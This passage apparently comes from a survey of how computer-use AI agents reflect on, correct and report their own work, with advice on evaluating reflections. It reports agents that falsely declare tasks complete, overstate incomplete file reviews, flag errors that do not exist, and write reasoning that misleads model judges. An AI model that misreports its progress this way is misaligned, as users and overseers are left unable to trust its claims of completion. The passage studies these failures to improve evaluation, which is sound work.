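Agents stuck repeating an action could sometimes propose alternatives. Lee and Choi had the model propose four actions from the same screen during these loops. All four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. One agent kept pressing the paste shortcut with an empty clipboard, while another of its proposals was to type the address directly. A simple rule that excluded the repeated action, combined with a stricter stopping rule, raised success from 35.3% to 38.8%. Having the agent write feedback to itself after every step lowered success to 33.3%, though that figure comes from a single run.

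Larger models seem to make better use of feedback, particularly when the harness ties it to visible evidence. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen. When the agent tries to stop, a separate judge checks for direct evidence of each condition and for confirmation of actions such as saving or sending. If anything is missing, the agent has to continue. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 71.7% of OSWorld tasks with this check and 68.8% without it, a difference of about ten tasks. When Lee and Choi gave the small Qwen model a similar verifier, its success rate fell slightly.

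The usefulness of a reflection also depends on how much of the run its writer can see. *OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent that comments on the run after each step. With GPT-5-Mini, the system completed 54.4% of OSWorld tasks without these comments and 54.0% when the commenting agent saw only the last few steps. It completed 58.1% when the commenting agent also kept a summary of the whole run and screenshots of its milestones. The comments shortened the average run from 18.5 steps to about 15 but increased token use by well over 50%.

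The commenting agent also reported errors where there were none. It had trouble with subtle visual details, such as highlighted text and overlapping windows, and on some visually complex tasks the system did better without it. An evaluator who counted reported errors as signs of vigilance would have credited the agent for these false alarms.

### Undoing mistakes

After writing a reflection, an agent usually continues from the machine's current state. This isn't always enough, for example if the agent has overwritten a file that the user wanted to keep. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether agents can return a machine to an earlier, undamaged state.

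One test of recovery starts from successful runs that succeed again every time they are replayed. Evaluators stop each run partway, let a model take it off course, and hand it to the agent. The agent has recovered if the screen matches the earlier state and replaying the rest of the original run still completes the task. The replay is necessary because identical screenshots can hide differences, such as a changed configuration file. A written reflection that the screen looks normal again could therefore be accurate and still miss the damage.

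Agents left on their own rarely went back. When Bang and colleagues told them to go back, the success rate rose more than tenfold, so agents can undo much more than they normally try to. The directed agents also had a screenshot of the target state and a description of what the screenshot didn't show, which would make the job much easier. An agent that repairs the damage without going back gets no credit in this test, even if it would have completed the task.

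On longer tasks, agents seem to spend very little effort on correction. *OSWorld 2.0* divides runs into five-step windows and classifies the agent's activity in each. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of activity for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. Checking results made up another 9.8% on average, and understanding the screen made up 15.5%.

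A low share would be fine for an agent that makes no mistakes, but these agents finished few of their tasks, so they had plenty to correct. The figures come from one run per model, and nobody knows what share would be ideal. An agent could also spend far more time on repairs without making progress, as the loops in Lee and Choi's test illustrate.

XLANG Lab also found that agents sometimes noticed a problem without changing their plan. In the purchasing task, where a manager keeps revising the rules, agents tended to keep an early decision even when later messages should have overturned it. The agent's text may mention the new rule correctly while the order form still follows the old one.

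Correcting only some errors may not help much either. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in general, agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Runs in which the agent recovered from every error were more likely to succeed, but those in which it recovered from only some did about as well as those in which it recovered from none. Task difficulty may explain part of this, because easier tasks make both recovery and success more likely.

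### False claims of completion

The agent's final claim, that the task is done, matters most to a user. In Lee and Choi's test, with a limit of 100 steps, OpenCUA-7B made this claim falsely on about 241 of 361 OSWorld tasks. It completed only about 94 tasks, so at least roughly 70% of its completion claims were false.

Lee and Choi then made it harder for the agent to stop. When the agent declared a task done, the harness sampled more proposals for the next action and accepted the claim only if they all agreed that the task was done. False claims fell by about 70 per run of the benchmark, but completed tasks rose by only about 16. The number of attempts that ran out of steps rose by 45. Preventing a false claim usually didn't lead the agent to finish the task.

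These are small models, but larger ones also make false claims, though most of the evidence comes from outside the desktop. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared almost every altered task complete, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to a shop. The site reported success although the return had not gone through, and the agent stopped without checking the order. The tasks were designed to trick agents, so the rates of false claims would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

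Agents can also misjudge whether they have finished. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop applications for blind users, who may find it hard to check the screen themselves. In 19.1% of the attempts that completed only part of a command, the agent stopped too early or didn't stop when it should have. In one such attempt, the agent added the requested sheet to an Excel file, then kept adding more. In another kind of failure, the agent chose the PDF format for a Word document but never clicked the final "Save" button.

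A false claim may come from a misread screen, but there are signs that training also contributes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review sets of files rather than do desktop tasks, and compared their reports with the files they had opened. Agents often presented incomplete reviews as more thorough than they were. Requiring them to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but they still overclaimed in 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete. The paper suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, though it didn't test this.

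An agent's reasoning text can also mislead a model judge that reads it, so the judge's favourable verdict doesn't independently confirm what the agent wrote.

### Checking a reflection against the run

To use a reflection as evidence, an evaluator should compare it with the screen the agent had at the time, the action that followed, and the final state of the machine. In the Chrome run, for example, the agent incorrectly wrote at step 5 that it needed to sign in. At step 6 it correctly wrote that it might not need to, and its next action fitted the correction. An evaluator can check separately whether the extension ended up installed, using a script that reads Chrome's settings.

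When comparing a reflection with the screen, the evaluator should use only the screenshots the agent had already seen, so that the annotator's hindsight doesn't affect the judgment. Some claims, such as having saved a file, can be checked only by reading the file. The evaluator should also check a sample of steps where nothing went wrong, to find out how often the agent reports mistakes that don't exist.

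A different next action doesn't show that the agent has changed its approach, since it may only be clicking the same unresponsive button in a slightly different place. Even if the action is right, the agent might have chosen it without writing a reflection. If the machine can be restored to the same state, the evaluator can run the agent from there several times with the reflection and several times without it. If the agent recovers more often with the reflection, that would be good evidence that the reflection helped. No difference would suggest that the text was only a commentary.

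A reflection added to a finished recording can pass only the first of these comparisons. The person who made the recording produced the next action and the final state, so a correct reflection is evidence that the annotating model can recognise a mistake once its result is on the screen. The evaluator has to run an agent trained on that text on a computer to find out whether it can do better than the person in the recording.
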